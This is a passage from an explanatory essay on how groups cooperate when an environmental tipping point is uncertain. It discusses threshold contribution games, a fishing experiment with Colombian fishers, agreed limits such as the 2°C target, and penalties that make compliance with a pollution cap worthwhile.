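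Governments also negotiate repeatedly and may learn more along the way. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay up to $4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, players lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposed a total for the fund, and the average proposal became the group's agreed target.

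| Threshold | Average paid in | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, narrowed halfway to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, narrowed halfway to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Cooperation fell less than the drop from 90 to 42 percent suggests. Because the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the players could have guaranteed safety only by contributing all their money, and the best total for the group was about $107. The groups contributed close to that amount, so they had good reason to accept most of the remaining risk.

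The last row is more troubling because only two of the ten groups reached $132, the total that would have made them completely safe. The narrower range seemed to help, although with only ten groups of each kind the improvement could be due to chance. The groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range. At that total, each player had $20 left and an even chance of losing $18 of it, so they would keep $11 on average. If each had paid in $2 more, they would have kept $18 for certain.

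Information can also help by showing who is serious about cooperating. In a game by Stangenberg and Xu (2025), the success rate rose by 12 percentage points when players could obtain information about an uncertain threshold, and by another 11 points when they could also see whether their partner had obtained it.

### Fishers on the Colombian coast

Students playing with poker chips may behave differently from people who live off a shared resource, so Schill and Rocha (2019), in *Uncertainty can help protect local commons in the face of climate change*, recruited 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared an imaginary stock of 50 fish, and each fisher earned 500 pesos, about 14 US cents, per fish caught. They could talk face to face, but they chose their catches in private and then learned only the size of the stock.

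After six rounds, the researchers told most groups about a climate event that would slow the stock's recovery whenever fewer than 28 fish remained. Some groups knew that the event had happened. Others faced a 50 percent chance of it in each round, or an unknown chance between 10 and 90 percent. A control group of fishers kept playing without a threshold.

Groups without a threshold left a median of 27 fish in the water. The median was about 29 when a threshold was certain and 31 with either kind of uncertainty. Five of the 16 groups without a threshold emptied the fishery, but none of the 16 that faced an unknown chance of a threshold did.

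In a simple comparison, the differences in stock size among the three kinds of threat were not statistically significant. After Schill and Rocha allowed for differences between communities and for how each group had played earlier, stocks were about 5 fish larger when the chance of a threshold was unknown than when the threshold was certain. Where the fishers lived could matter more. In one community, 44 percent of the groups emptied the fishery, while in two others none did.

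Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, analysed individual fishers' choices in the same experiment. All three threats led the fishers to catch less, and cooperation did not break down. Groups that reached agreements did better, and strict quotas seem to have worked better than loose promises to fish less.

The fishers faced a different kind of uncertainty from the participants in Magdeburg, whose results look like the opposite of these. The fishers knew exactly where the threshold was and were unsure only whether it would apply. Leaving 28 fish was safe either way, but catching even one more could cross the threshold. Each fisher's choice could therefore still decide the outcome, as in the lake game with a known threshold.

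In the game, staying safe also meant giving up only 8 fish, once, by keeping a stock of 28 instead of 20. A stock of 28 grew by 10 fish a round, the same as a stock of 20 without the climate event. If a group crossed the threshold after the event, growth fell to 1 fish a round.

Schill and Rocha suggest another reason. When the stock dropped unexpectedly, fishers who were unsure about the climate event could blame it instead of each other, so trust lasted longer. Talking face to face probably helped too. The experiment cannot show how much each mattered.

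Another difference is that the laboratory studies mainly compare an uncertain threshold with a known one, while the clearest field result compares an uncertain threshold with none. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. It is therefore consistent to think that warning people about a possible threshold encourages restraint, but less than it would if they knew where the threshold was.

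*Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds* (Schill and Rocha, 2023) advises researchers to focus less on the exact likelihood of a threshold and more on telling people what might have one and what would happen if it were crossed. This advice is sensible when people know roughly where the threshold is. When they don't, the Magdeburg results suggest that narrowing the range is also valuable, provided it becomes narrow enough.

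### Agreeing on a limit

Parties who cannot locate a threshold can still agree on a limit and treat it as the threshold. A strict precautionary rule would set the limit at the safe end of the range, which for the ten farms means a total cut of 200 kilograms. This gives each farm a definite share and lets the others see whether it has fallen short. The Rio wording of the precautionary principle does neither, because it only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

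In *Three views of two degrees*, Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) defend the 2°C limit on global warming as a focal point, a number that many parties can converge on. They think this makes more sense than treating the limit as the edge of a catastrophe or the result of weighing costs against benefits. They trace the number to a marginal remark in an early paper on climate policy.

Some of the experiments support this idea. The fishers' strict quotas seem to have worked, and the Vienna students were more likely to reach the threshold when they could exchange proposals and pledges. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier game in which an intermediate target slightly improved a group's chance of reaching the final one, though its players knew the final threshold.

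In the Magdeburg experiment, when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, about a third of the students proposed the completely safe target of 200, but their groups bought fewer than 100. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate policy, where governments endorsed the 2°C limit in 2009 and then pledged too little to meet it. *Anchor Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes global temperature targets for producing mainly promises. The limit itself can also be disputed. The Paris Agreement mentions both 1.5°C and 2°C, and *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, attributes this to deep uncertainty about where the danger lies.

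An agreed limit fails in such cases because it doesn't change what each party gains by cheating. If the ten farms agree to cut 20 kilograms each, a farm that cuts only 19 still saves 1 and loses 0.30. A fine of more than 0.70 for each missing kilogram would make it cheaper to comply. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so each country wanted to join as long as the others joined. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such measures for the climate instead of relying on fear of a threshold.

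Penalties work only if the parties can tell who has broken the agreement, and it is hard to measure how much phosphorus runs off each field. *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) argues that climate policy needs several goals, with indicators based on what governments and firms can deliver. The farms could likewise keep the 200-kilogram target for the lake but base each farm's quota on something they can check, such as how much fertiliser it buys.
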